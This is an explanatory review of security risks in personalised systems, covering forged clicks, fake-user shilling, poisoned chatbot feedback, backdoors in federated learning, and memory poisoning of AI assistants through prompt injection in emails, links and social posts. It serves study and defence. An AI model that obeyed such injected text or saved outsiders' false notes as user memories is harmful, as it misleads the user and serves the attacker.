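# Security risks of personalising machine-learning outputs for individual users

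## What personalisation is and what it exposes

Personalisation means making a system's output depend on stored information about the user as well as on the current request. Recommenders and advertising networks have long done this on the web, and the makers of AI assistants have done it since 2024. The stored information makes outputs more useful, but outsiders can falsify or steal it, observers can learn about the user from the outputs, and the company that keeps it can use it to steer the user.

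In symbols, let x be the request, y the output and P the profile, meaning all the user-specific information that the system draws on. A system without personalisation computes y = f(x), so two people who type the same words get the same answer, give or take some randomness. A personalised system computes

y = f(x, P)

and two people can get different answers because their profiles differ. Advertising in ChatGPT can run either way. According to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a user who switches ad personalisation off still sees ads, but the system chooses them from the current chat alone. With the setting on, past chats and memory can count as well.

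In *Personalization Meets Safety*, Luo, Han and colleagues (2026) split the profile into a compact description of the user (U) and a record of past interactions (M). For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, they write y = LLM(x, U, M). An attacker may target either part, so a single P for the whole profile is enough for most security questions.

An assistant's profile might record that its user is vegetarian, has a health condition and is looking for a new job. If the user asks where to take six colleagues to lunch, the assistant will favour restaurants with good vegetarian food, where it would otherwise list popular places nearby. Few people would mind a waiter knowing their diet. A doctor and perhaps a pharmacist should know about the health condition, but an insurer could use it against the user. It is fine for a recruiter to know about the job search, but the user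 could be seriously harmed if their current employer found out, and any of the six colleagues might tell the employer.

Personalisation has real benefits. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of ChatGPT's current memory system, shows answers with and without memory side by side. In one pair, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash metering on an underwater camera. The answer without memory is a long general checklist, and the user still has to work out which parts fit together. The answer with memory starts from the user's camera, housing and two models of flash, recommends a trigger that fits one of the flashes, and adds that probably no single trigger will work with both. OpenAI chose the examples, but in this one memory clearly saves the user effort.

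Leaving the profile out can even be more dangerous than including it. Luo and colleagues cite an evaluation across seven sensitive domains in which giving models the user's context raised safety scores by 43.2%. A medication dose that suits most people may be wrong for someone with the health condition in the example, and a model can't allow for the condition if it doesn't have that information.

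### The forms a profile takes

Many profiles are just logs of behaviour, such as ratings, clicks and purchases. Ad systems use these logs to guess a person's interests, and an assistant can search them for past choices. Recommenders often use them for collaborative filtering, which finds people whose past choices resemble the user's and suggests things they liked that the user hasn't tried. A food-delivery app can rank vegetarian dishes higher for a user who never stated a preference, because their orders overlap with those of other people who never order meat. Since these suggestions depend partly on other people's data, someone who creates enough fake accounts can change what real users see.

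Typed attributes are fields with values, such as diet = vegetarian or age = 30. They suit advertising because an advertiser can request an audience by attribute, and the platform can infer missing values from behaviour. A recommender can use them as filters, and an assistant can receive them as a few lines of text before the request. Advertising inside a chatbot relies less strictly on such fields. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a system that weighs the current conversation, the ad's text, "context hints" in which advertisers describe relevant conversations, and, if the user permits it, signals from the user's wider history.

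AI assistants typically personalise their responses using text memories. A language model on its own retains nothing between conversations. It works on the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at one time. Memory is software around the model that saves notes (such as "User is vegetarian") and later places relevant ones in the context window beside the new request. Recommender and ad systems can use the same notes, as ChatGPT's ads do.

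A user embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a user's history. Recommenders and ad systems also compute embeddings for their items, and rank items higher the closer their embeddings are to the user's. An assistant can take a user embedding as input alongside the words of the request. Embeddings can compress a history severely. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reviews one design that reduces 50 recorded events to 16 vectors and another that turns a whole history into a single vector.

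Per-user fine-tuning stores the user's profile in the model. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of data, in this case one person's data, such as old emails or corrections to earlier drafts. Often the training changes only a small add-on set of weights, so a provider can keep one copy of the large model and a small file for each user. A recommender or ad system can fine-tune its ranking model in the same way. The user's vegetarian diet, for example, is then not stored as a statement that anyone could read or delete. Apart from privacy risks, Luo and colleagues warn that training on even harmless user data can weaken the model's earlier safety training.

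A text note is easy for a user to check and delete, but it is just as easy for a thief to read. Embeddings and weights are harder for the user to check or delete and harder for a thief to read.

### How information gets in and out

A write path is any route by which information enters a profile, and a read path is any route by which the profile influences an output. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the memory of an AI agent (an assistant that can act through tools such as email or a browser) as a store, a function that writes to it and a function that retrieves from it.

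They identify four ways that information enters an agent's memory. A message may explicitly tell the agent to remember something. The developer's standing instructions may tell the model to save whatever seems relevant. When a conversation ends or outgrows the context window, the agent may save a summary of it. After finishing a task, the agent may also save the steps as a procedure to reuse. In all but the first case, the model chooses what to store.

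Users rarely give such commands. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues collected the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, and found 2,050 saved memories. Users had asked for 84 of them, or 4%. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), Zaman and Hoque found nearly the same share, under 5%, among 7,051 memories of 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both teams searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember" or "store", so they will have missed some requests in unusual wording, though hardly enough to change the conclusion.

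Some of these notes concern health, although OpenAI states that it trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless the user asks. In the sample of Dash, Wu and colleagues, 35% of participants had health information in memory. Their percentages imply roughly 90 health entries, but users made only 84 requests to remember anything. Unless nearly all those requests concerned health, the system saved many of the health entries unasked. The count is rough because a language model labelled the entries and agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time. Zaman and Hoque report health data in 41% of memories, but most of those entries held only an age, gender or occupation. Entries about symptoms or stigmatised conditions came to 260, just under 4% of the total.

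Both audits covered ChatGPT's older system of separate saved notes. The newer system keeps a running synthesis of many conversations in the background. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources of memory. Because anyone can email a user, a connected Gmail account could let text written by outsiders influence that memory.

An assistant rarely needs the whole profile to handle a request. Retrieval selects the stored items that are relevant to the current request. A common method computes an embedding for the request and each note, then selects the notes whose embeddings are closest to the request's. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also lists keyword matching and searches through graphs of linked facts. In the kind of agent that *Beyond Similarity* (2026) examines, the selected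 notes enter the model's context before it answers or calls a tool. A more exact formula is y = f(x, r(x, P)), where r selects the part of P that is relevant to x. If r works well, a question about lunch retrieves the note about the user's diet but not the one about their job search. Li and colleagues point out that some notes may never be retrieved, and others may reach the model without affecting its output.

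The output y includes the reply on the screen and any searches or other actions that the assistant carries out along the way. OpenAI gives the example of ChatGPT refining a restaurant search with the user's location or diet. The search engine's operator then also receives those details.

Personalisation raises four security questions. The first is who can change P through the write path. The second is who can infer P from the outputs, since y depends on P. The third is who receives the contents of P when an assistant passes on a stored fact directly, and whether the user would have shared that fact in that setting. The fourth is whose interests the use of P serves, since that depends on how f was designed. For example, an assistant could use the job search to find suitable vacancies or to sell the user an overpriced course, and P could be accurate and confidential in both cases.

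### Who might attack

An outsider has no account on the system and can't see the profile, but can put text where the assistant will come across it, such as on a web page, in a shared document or in an email. Dash, Ge and colleagues assume an attacker with only this access, who can't read or edit the memory, change the developer's instructions or pose as the user. The attacker's main method is prompt injection, which is text in material that a language model reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. It works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with no structural boundary between instructions and information. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) treats the user and the developer as trusted and outside data as untrusted, but the model has no reliable way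 to enforce that distinction.

The developer of an add-on tool has slightly more access. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes a malicious tool on a public marketplace and waits for agents to adopt it. The tool receives whatever the agent sends it and can reply with its own text. Many agents protect privacy mainly by keeping each user's memory separate, but this helps little here because the tool runs within the victim's own session.

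Another user can mount an attack with only an ordinary account. In a recommender, that account is enough to influence other people's suggestions, since everyone's ratings feed everyone's suggestions. Assistants usually store each user's memory separately, but where an agent's memory mixes entries from several people, one of them can write records that later shape another's answers. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) studies an attacker of this kind, who has no special privileges and can send as many queries as the rate limits allow. The account holder can also be the attacker. In one scenario from *Beyond Similarity*, a user plants an innocent-looking background in memory so that a later harmful request seems legitimate.

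A business partner deals with the user's agent legitimately, like the restaurant that takes the booking in the running example, or a recruiter arranging an interview. Li and colleagues define this attacker narrowly. The partner may send a limited number of ordinary requests within one kind of task and see the agent's replies and visible actions, but may not ask the agent to reveal its memory. The partner can still vary the requests and compare the agent's choices, and a run of meatless menus can reveal something about the user's diet.

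The provider runs the system, holds the whole profile and decides what f does with it. It doesn't need to break in, so "attacker" is often the wrong word, but its interests can differ from the user's. OpenAI promises that advertisers receive only aggregated data on views and clicks, never conversations, but its own ad system may still use memory to choose the ads. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, report that by September 2025 all the major providers had consumer data collection on by default. A provider also doesn't always control what happens to the data. The same paper reports that a US federal court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve even chats that users had deleted.

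### How a stored profile changes the security problem

Ordinary prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the model's context, but an injection saved to a user's profile can keep working after that text is gone. Suppose the assistant reads a doctored page and saves a false note that the user has stopped looking for a job. Retrieval can bring that note into any later conversation, where it looks like something the user said. Cases of this kind have already appeared in commercial products. Lin and colleagues add that defenders can no longer judge inputs one at a time, because a cluster of slightly slanted notes can shift an agent's behaviour even if no single note would trip a filter.

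Tampering is also hard to notice. When everyone gets the same answer to x, everyone can see an altered answer, and somebody is likely to complain. Under personalisation each user sees a different y, and nobody else has a copy to compare. Users may not see P either. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) makes this point about OpenClaw, a personal agent that people use through a messaging window that doesn't show its stored notes. ChatGPT does show a summary of its memory and sometimes lists sources under a reply, though OpenAI warns that both can be incomplete.

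ChatGPT also offers temporary chats without personalisation, and Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes an option to regenerate an answer without it. A suspicious user can therefore obtain something close to f(x) and compare it with the personalised answer. However, the two should differ anyway, so a difference alone does not prove tampering.

A profile is also valuable to an attacker because it condenses private information. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, call chat histories a rich repository of such information, including people's secrets, and a profile contains much the same material in less space. More than half the memories sampled by Dash, Wu and colleagues contained psychological information, and one of their examples records a fear of failure over career decisions. Zaman and Hoque reproduce, with identifying details replaced, a single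 entry that gives a farmer's age, occupation and treatment for severe depression. In a raw chat history, such facts may be weeks apart among questions about spreadsheets and recipes, but anyone who obtains the profile in the running example gets the diet, the illness and the job search in three lines.

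## Poisoning a profile with forged clicks and fake users

An attacker who can fake clicks, views or ratings can change what a person sees without breaking into anything. One way is profile poisoning, which means getting false or hostile content into a profile so that later outputs to that user change. With a behavioural profile, the attacker forges actions in the victim's history, which alters P in y = f(x, P). The other way is shilling, which means creating fake user accounts. The victim's history stays accurate, but collaborative filtering compares it with the fake accounts' histories.

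### Forged actions in the victim's own history

Researchers poisoned profiles with clicks and searches about a decade before anyone planted text in an AI assistant's memory. Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013), in *Take This Personally*, poisoned profiles on the live versions of YouTube, Google and Amazon. The victim only had to open a web page that the attacker controlled.

The attack has three steps. First, the attacker uses published papers or experiments with spare accounts to work out how a user's history affects what the service shows. Second, the attacker chooses seed actions, a small set of views or searches that will make the service promote the attacker's target. Third, the attacker's page makes the victim's browser submit those actions, a technique called cross-site request forgery. The browser sends each request with the victim's login attached, so the service records it as something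 the victim did.

YouTube's recommendations relied heavily on pairs of videos that the same people tended to watch. To promote a target video, Xing and colleagues looked for "seeds", other videos that led YouTube to suggest the target to a brand-new account. For each seed, they forged one request reporting that the victim had started the video and another reporting a long viewing. Some seeds also led YouTube to suggest videos that the attacker didn't want to promote. They forged only the first request for those unwanted videos, because YouTube didn't recommend videos that a user had already watched.

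The researchers tried this attack with 100 channels, picked at random from the 2,000 with the most subscribers. For each channel, they polluted a fresh account and opened 114 videos. Target videos appeared in the suggestion list every time and took both places YouTube reserved for personal recommendations. The attack also worked for a channel the researchers had just created. Volunteers watched its two videos one after the other, and fewer than 70 views of each were enough for YouTube to link them.

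New accounts are easy to poison because they have no viewing history to compete with the forged entries. In a trial with 22 volunteers who had long viewing histories, 14 (64%) saw a target video beside each of the three videos they chose to watch. Longer histories seemed to give some protection, but one account with almost 3,500 past viewings showed the targets nearly 80% of the time. The volunteers watched their videos immediately after the attack, so the trial didn't measure how long the effect lasts.

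Google personalised search results in two ways, and forged searches worked much better against the one that let a user's last few searches influence the next ones. For example, someone who searched for inexpensive furniture and then for maternity clothes would see more results for inexpensive maternity clothes. By forging one to three searches with keywords distinctive to a page, Xing and colleagues raised the rank of 371 of 846 pages that were already on the first page of results (44%) and brought 358 of 1,290 lower-ranked pages onto the first page (28%). The effect wore off after four searches or ten minutes, whichever came first.

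Google also built a longer-term profile from the whole search history. Forging 25 searches to manipulate this profile raised the ranking of only 17% of first-page results in a way that lasted through 20 unrelated searches, and moved under 1% of lower-ranked pages onto the first page. The 17% figure is generous, because the researchers tried up to 25 sets of keywords for each page and counted a success if any set worked.

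Amazon based its suggestions on the latest products viewed and the latest search, which it kept in a browser cookie, so a victim's older history offered no protection. On average, the attack put about 78% of 3,200 best-selling products onto the victim's home page. It succeeded with only 5% of gift cards, partly because Amazon kept recommending its own. It was also less effective for obscure products, which had few links to other products people bought.

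Browsers' protections against one site interfering with another couldn't stop this attack. The same-origin policy, for example, prevents a page on one site from reading another site's data, but an attacker can forge a click by sending a request without reading the reply. The companies running the services also wanted to receive requests from other sites. Google, for instance, recorded searches that people entered on third-party pages, and browsers couldn't distinguish these requests from forged ones.

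The defence therefore had to come from the service. It could issue a token with its own pages and ignore any request that arrived without one, but it would then lose the data it gathered from other sites. YouTube could also have checked whether a report of a long viewing arrived suspiciously soon after the video started, though an attacker could get round that by waiting or by using a very short video as the seed. Xing and colleagues admit that their attacks were fragile, and the success rates describe these sites as they were in 2013. The underlying conflict is harder to fix, because each extra signal a service accepts about its users is another one for attackers to forge.

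### Polluting ad profiles for money

Meng, Xing and colleagues (2014), in *Your Online Interests*, applied the same attack to advertising, where the profit is more direct than in promoting a video, which may not pay. A website that sells ad space earns more if advertisers consider its visitors valuable. Its owner can load pages about business or health in a hidden frame, so that the ad network records interests the visitor never had. Advertisers then pay extra to show the visitor ads meant for somebody else.

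The researchers tested two kinds of targeting. Re-marketing shows people ads from a company whose website they visited earlier, while behavioural targeting chooses ads by broader interests that the network infers from browsing. To measure the effect on both, the researchers replayed a week of browsing by 619 real people through browsers they controlled, then compared the ads that DoubleClick, a large ad exchange, delivered to polluted and clean copies of each profile. The exchange and its ads were real, but the experiment did not target any actual person.

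Pollution with a single re-marketing campaign affected an average of 55.6% of the ads shown, compared with under 2% without pollution, and a maximum of 74%. With five campaigns, the average rose to 88%. Behavioural targeting was harder to influence. The largest change was a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of shopping ads. When the researchers polluted profiles with health pages, the share of health ads rose from 23% to 31%.

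Across 19 real websites, behavioural pollution raised estimated ad revenue by 2.3% on average, re-marketing pollution by 29.6%, and the two together by 33.9%. The researchers had no access to the sites' accounts, so they based these estimates on published relative prices for ad categories. Some sites gained nothing, probably because their owners had restricted which ads could appear.

DoubleClick didn't check where an advertiser's re-marketing code was running, so a fraudulent site could copy it. Tying the code to the advertiser's own domain would have been a fairly simple way to stop the copying, but a fraudulent site could still have loaded the advertiser's real page in a hidden frame. Meng and colleagues also suggest a delay before newly visited pages affect a profile. Honest advertisers might object, because re-marketing works best while the person is still thinking about the purchase.

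### How fake users change a real user's recommendations

A shilling attacker only needs to make fake accounts that look similar enough to the victim for the recommender to base the victim's recommendations on the accounts' preferences. The victim doesn't have to visit a particular page.

A classic form of collaborative filtering predicts the rating that user u would give item i from the ratings of similar users v. In Lam and Riedl (2004), *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, the formula is

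p(u, i) = r̄(u) + Σ w(u, v) × [r(v, i) − r̄(v)] / Σ |w(u, v)|

where r̄(u) is the user's average rating, r(v, i) is the rating that v gave the item, and w(u, v) measures how similar the two users' tastes are. The sums run over the similar users who have rated the item. In words, the system starts from the user's average and moves up or down according to whether similar people liked the item more or less than they usually like things.

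Suppose a food-delivery app uses this method, and Ana, a vegetarian, has rated three dishes. The app will recommend either mushroom pie or chicken noodles.

| User | Lentil curry | Falafel | Beef burger | Mushroom pie | Chicken noodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 | ? | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Cara | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Dan | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Each of three fakes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

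Without the fakes, the app predicts Ana's ratings from Ben's and Cara's. Their ratings of the first three dishes rise and fall with hers, so each has a similarity of 1 to Ana by the usual measure, the Pearson correlation. Dan's tastes are the reverse of Ana's, and the app ignores users with negative similarity, as Lam and Riedl's version does. Each real user's average rating is 3. The prediction is 3 + (1 + 0)/2 = 3.5 for the pie and 3 + (−1 + 0)/2 = 2.5 for the noodles, so the app recommends the pie.

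Now the seller of the noodles adds the three fake accounts. They also have a similarity of 1 with Ana. Their average rating is 3.4, so each rates the noodles 1.6 above its average and the pie 0.4 below. The predictions become

noodles: 3 + (−1 + 0 + 3 × 1.6)/5 = 3.76

pie: 3 + (1 + 0 − 3 × 0.4)/5 = 2.96

and the app recommends chicken noodles to a vegetarian. Two fakes would have been enough, and a single one would have produced a tie.

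These fakes carry out an average attack. They give every other dish roughly its average rating among real users, which makes them resemble many people at once, and give the target dish the maximum. In a random attack, which is cruder, the fakes rate the other dishes at random, so the attacker needs to know little more than the general spread of ratings. In a bandwagon attack, they give top marks to a few very popular dishes, which are easy to identify, and random ratings to some others. Since many real users like the popular dishes, the fakes acquire many neighbours. A segment attack aims at one group. To reach vegetarians, for example, the fakes would give top marks to dishes that vegetarians tend to like.

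Lam and Riedl tested random and average attacks offline on a copy of data from MovieLens, a film recommender run by their research group. The data contained about a million ratings by 7,463 users, and the attacks were meant to promote 22 films. Before the attack, each user's top 40 recommendations contained 0.57 of these films on average. Adding 100 average-attack accounts raised this to roughly 11.5. Random attacks had less effect. With 100 accounts, they raised predicted ratings by 0.83 on the five-point scale, compared with 1.3 for the average attack.

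A version of the algorithm that compared items instead of users was much more resistant to attack. After the strongest attempts at promotion, a user's top 40 still contained fewer than one of the target films on average.

### Faking visits to pairs of items

Many websites don't need ratings to make recommendations. They count how often people visit two items in the same session and use the counts for lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed". Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked these counts directly. They describe a formula from YouTube's published design in which the similarity of items i and j is

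s(i, j) = w(i, j) / [w(i) × w(j)]

where w(i, j) is the number of times people visited both, and w(i) and w(j) are the total visits to each.

Dividing by the totals stops popular items from appearing in every list, but it also helps attackers. Suppose a well-known video has 5,000 views, and 50 of them, or 1%, came from people who also watched video i. A new video with 20 views, all of them fakes paired with i, has 100%, so its similarity score is a hundred times higher. YouTube excluded videos below a minimum number of views, but an attacker can fake enough views to reach it.

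Yang and colleagues tested the attack on live sites using one ordinary server and a service, costing about $10 a month, that disguised its address. On YouTube they sent about 2,400 fake joint visits every 12 hours. After three weeks, each of the 20 promoted videos appeared in the recommendation lists beside an average of more than 200 other videos, which together had over 600,000 past views. Anyone who opened one of those other videos could see the promoted one, whereas Xing and colleagues had to get each victim to open a page.

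The attack also succeeded on eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, though on a smaller scale. A promoted restaurant on Yelp appeared beside more than 20 others, and a LinkedIn profile gained about 15 appearances. Demoting a competitor was possible but took more work, because the attacker had to promote several other items to push the competitor off a list.

### Catching fakes, and fakes that look normal

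Some fake accounts should be easy to spot. In Lam and Riedl's experiment, every fake user rated all 3,404 films, while the average real user had rated 134. A hundred fakes made up little more than 1% of users but added about a third as many ratings as all the real users together. Lam and Riedl made no effort to hide the fakes, but they worried that an operator who monitored only the usual measure of accuracy could still miss them. No attack raised the average prediction error by more than 0.023 points, because the attacks greatly changed the predictions for a few films and barely affected the rest.

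A better method is for the operator to search for groups of accounts with unusually similar ratings and give them no weight. Fakes tend to come in batches, and if one script creates 50 accounts, their ratings will probably resemble one another more than real people's ratings do. The operator can also check whether an obscure product suddenly shares hundreds of visits with a few better-known ones, which may mean someone is promoting it. Yang and colleagues proposed this second check but couldn't test it, since outsiders don't have the platforms' records of who visited what and when.

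Other measures make an attack harder. A site can show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, to visitors who send many requests. It can also limit how much any one registered account contributes to the link between two items. In Yang and colleagues' synthetic tests, showing view counts only as ranges of 2,000 cut the effect of the attack by about 40%, because the attacker could no longer calculate how many fake visits each item needed.

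*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds the text of the items to the evidence for detecting fake users. Its detector first picks out suspicious accounts using behavioural checks that need little computing power. A language model then examines the titles and descriptions of the items involved to see whether each account's choices make sense. For example, an account that clicks on baby clothes, motor oil and one obscure phone charger might have normal activity statistics but still be unlikely to belong to a real person. The detector worked against six types of attack, and the team reports good results on types the detector hadn't encountered before.

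All these methods rely on some difference between fake and real users, and an attacker who knows what it is can try to remove it. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tailors the fake data to a specific type of algorithm instead of using the same approach for all of them. In *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020), the attacker trains a substitute recommender and uses it to learn which fake behaviour works best. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) extends this research to the neural networks that were replacing simpler methods.

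Language models can now simulate the fake users. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) uses them for attackers who know little about the target system. According to *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defences with fixed rules based on known attacks often miss data that language models generate. Stricter rules might catch more of it, but they would also discard ratings from real people with unusual tastes.

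### Recommenders that read item descriptions

A seller may not need fake users to manipulate a recommender built on a language model. The model processes item descriptions, which the seller writes, so the seller can change the text that the system matches with a user's profile without changing the profile.

*Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) studies recommenders that retrieve item descriptions from a database and then use a language model to turn them into recommendations. The attacker uses another language model to rewrite a description, with a limit on how much of it can change. The rewrite can add emotional language, borrow phrases from similar items, or do both. Because the description keeps its original meaning, a moderator may see nothing wrong with it. Such rewriting is also awkward to ban because there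 is no sharp line between it and ordinary marketing.

*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes such attacks as much cheaper than injecting large numbers of fake users. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the model, and text written to fool one model often fools others. Outsiders also don't know the instructions the operator gives the model, an obstacle that *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) addresses. However, the 2025 survey calls research on these attacks preliminary. The tests on YouTube and eBay, though older, are still much stronger evidence of what an attacker could do to a working service.

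### Feedback that trains a model shared by everyone

The chatbot equivalent of a fake rating is a dishonest thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply. Some providers use people's votes to train the model further, and if many people share the model, one person's votes can affect everybody's answers. The attacker changes the shared model f itself, so even users without profiles can be victims.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with an ordinary account, who can write prompts and vote on the model's replies but can't write the replies. To get a falsehood into the training data, the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one whenever it appears. The random choice helps because a vote changes the model most when the reply could have gone either way, and very little when the model was already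 certain to give that reply.

The researchers trained a small open model on 2,000 votes, 200 of them poisoned. Some of the poisoned votes concerned an invented animal called a wag. On questions with two possible answers, the model chose the false claim about invented things 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the question to the original prompt. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a provider that checked only overall quality would miss the attack. Average error similarly failed to reveal the fake film ratings in Lam and Riedl's study.

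Honest votes weakened the attack less than one might expect. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose false financial news in 73% of the two-choice questions, compared with 34% without poisoning. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the poisoned votes all push the model in the same direction, while the honest ones concern other subjects and do little to counteract them.

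The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 votes, even when 40% were poisoned, the model reverted to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. With 10,000 votes, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The attack was more effective with insecure code, where only 200 poisoned votes led the model to skip an important security check in 60% of its answers to coding requests. This is probably because the model could already write the insecure version, and training only had to make it do so more often.

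A second training method produced effects of 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to their main result, but that seems overstated, since the main result was 51% and 65%.

They demonstrated all of this only in simulation. They constructed the poisoned voting records themselves, used a public dataset to represent honest users, and trained models with about seven billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial ones. GPT-5 did go along with the coin-flip request and gave the false statement 43% of the time, but the team could not train it on the resulting votes. Real providers may also filter feedback in ways that outsiders can't observe. An attacker would have to get enough votes past any such filters without knowing which votes the provider had used.

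### Backdoors in personalised federated learning

Federated learning lets many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Each device, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes to the server, which combines them. In personalised federated learning, every client ends up with its own version of the model, such as a phone keyboard adapted to one person's way of writing. Some systems fine-tune the whole shared model on each device. Others keep certain layers private, so that each client trains them only on its own data.

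A malicious client can return changes that contain a backdoor. As *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) explains, a model with a backdoor does its normal job well but misbehaves when a particular trigger is present. The trigger might be a small pattern in an image that makes the model mistake one road sign for another.

Personalisation ought to offer some protection against backdoors, because fine-tuning the shared model on a client's clean data may remove them, and attackers can't directly alter layers that clients keep private. *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) tested this with a single malicious client and found that private layers made attacks much harder. *You can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) soon disputed that conclusion.

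Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Lurking in the shadows*, found that personalisation weakened older backdoor attacks, but designed a new one that survived it. Their attacker adjusts the trigger until learning the backdoor changes the model in almost the same direction as learning its real task. Fine-tuning on clean data then no longer removes the backdoor, because that would undo some of what makes the model useful. The attack worked against ten personalisation methods and got past six defences. Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bad-PFL*, also found that hand-made triggers rarely survived personalisation, and developed a replacement.

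In *DCInject*, Birhan, Wesego and colleagues (2026) hide the trigger in the frequencies that make up an image, which changes the whole picture slightly instead of adding a visible patch. With 10 malicious clients out of 100, the attack succeeded on 96.8% of test images in one common dataset and 100% in a dataset of road signs. After a defence designed to make a model unlearn backdoors, the attack still succeeded between 66% and 90% of the time, depending on the network and the version of the attack.

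In the same experiments, however, an older attack using a simple patch trigger succeeded between 92% and 98% of the time before any defence was applied. Personalisation therefore gave almost no protection in that set-up, although Lyu and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues, found that it could stop this kind of attack. How much it helps probably depends on details such as which layers stay private and how long each client trains.

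Lyu et al. and Birhan et al. both simulated their clients and used standard research datasets, mostly of small images. Neither team attacked a deployed system or a model that adapts to a person's writing. Birhan et al. also gave the attacker control of a tenth of all clients, which would mean 100,000 phones for a keyboard with a million users.

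## Planting false memories in AI assistants

Forged clicks and fake ratings shift statistics, so an attacker usually needs many of them. An assistant's memory is mostly sentences, and one false sentence may be enough. Suppose a restaurant emails the user from the running example, and the email leads the assistant to save a note that the user always holds team lunches there. A month later the user asks where to take six colleagues, and the assistant recommends that restaurant.

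Memory poisoning is profile poisoning aimed at the memory of an AI assistant. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, model it as two separate sessions. In the first, the user makes a request x and the assistant reads some outside material d, such as an email. The assistant then updates the profile P:

P′ = P ∪ w(x, d, P)

where w is whatever decides which notes to save. In a later session, the assistant answers a new request x′:

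y = f(x′, r(x′, P′))

where r selects the relevant notes. The email d doesn't appear in the second formula. The user may have deleted it by then, and the attacker has no part in the later conversation, but the false note is in P′ and can still change y.

Ordinary prompt injection ends with the session, while memory poisoning can affect later ones. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection to a reflected attack on a web page, in which malicious code runs only when the victim opens a doctored link. It compares memory poisoning to a stored attack, in which the website saves the code, perhaps in a comment, and the code runs whenever somebody loads the page. Memory poisoning often starts with a prompt injection, and the same email can attempt both an immediate theft and a lasting change to the assistant's memory.

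Poisoning the training data, as Hillel and colleagues did with dishonest votes, changes the model f for every user. Memory poisoning changes only one person's P, but the attacker doesn't have to wait for the provider to retrain the model.

### When the user clicks the link

Many assistants accept links that open a new chat with a request already filled in. A company can put a button on its website that uses such a link to ask the assistant to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant receives the whole request as the user's own message. This is harder to classify as memory poisoning than some other cases, because it depends on what the user agreed to.

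Microsoft defines memory poisoning as an outside party injecting "unauthorized" instructions or facts into an assistant's memory. If a button offers only a summary but also adds a note about a company to the assistant's memory, the note is poisoning, because the user authorised only the summary. If the button says plainly that the assistant will also remember the company, clicking it is closer to joining a mailing list, because the user has authorised the note even though the company chose the words.

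Consent covers only what the user understood. Someone who lets an assistant remember a company hasn't agreed to see that company ranked above its competitors in every future comparison. A note that causes this is still poisoning, even if the user knew that clicking would save it. The link's address usually shows the full request, but few people read a long web address before clicking, so this is weak evidence of consent. The assistant can't easily judge consent either, because it receives the same words whether or not the user understood the button.

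A true statement can also become a false memory. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an agent that posts an accurate description of its user's preference on a social platform. Another person's agent reads the post and saves the preference as its own user's. The saved memory is false about the second user, but a filter that looks for fabricated claims would not flag the post, because it is accurate.

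### The steps an attack must complete

A successful attack has five steps: entry, storage, concealment, retrieval and effect. The overall chance of success is the product

p(success) = p(entry) × p(storage) × p(concealment) × p(retrieval) × p(effect)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. An attack with an 80% chance at every step succeeds only 33% of the time, so a high figure for one step can be a poor guide to the whole.

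An attacker has to put the hostile text somewhere the assistant will read it. Email is convenient because anyone who knows the user's address can send a message, but a spam filter may stop it, or the user may never ask the assistant to look at it. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) studies another route, social media posts, and treats the delivery of a biased claim as separate from the delivery of the instruction to remember it. A defender who catches either the claim or the instruction may therefore miss the other.

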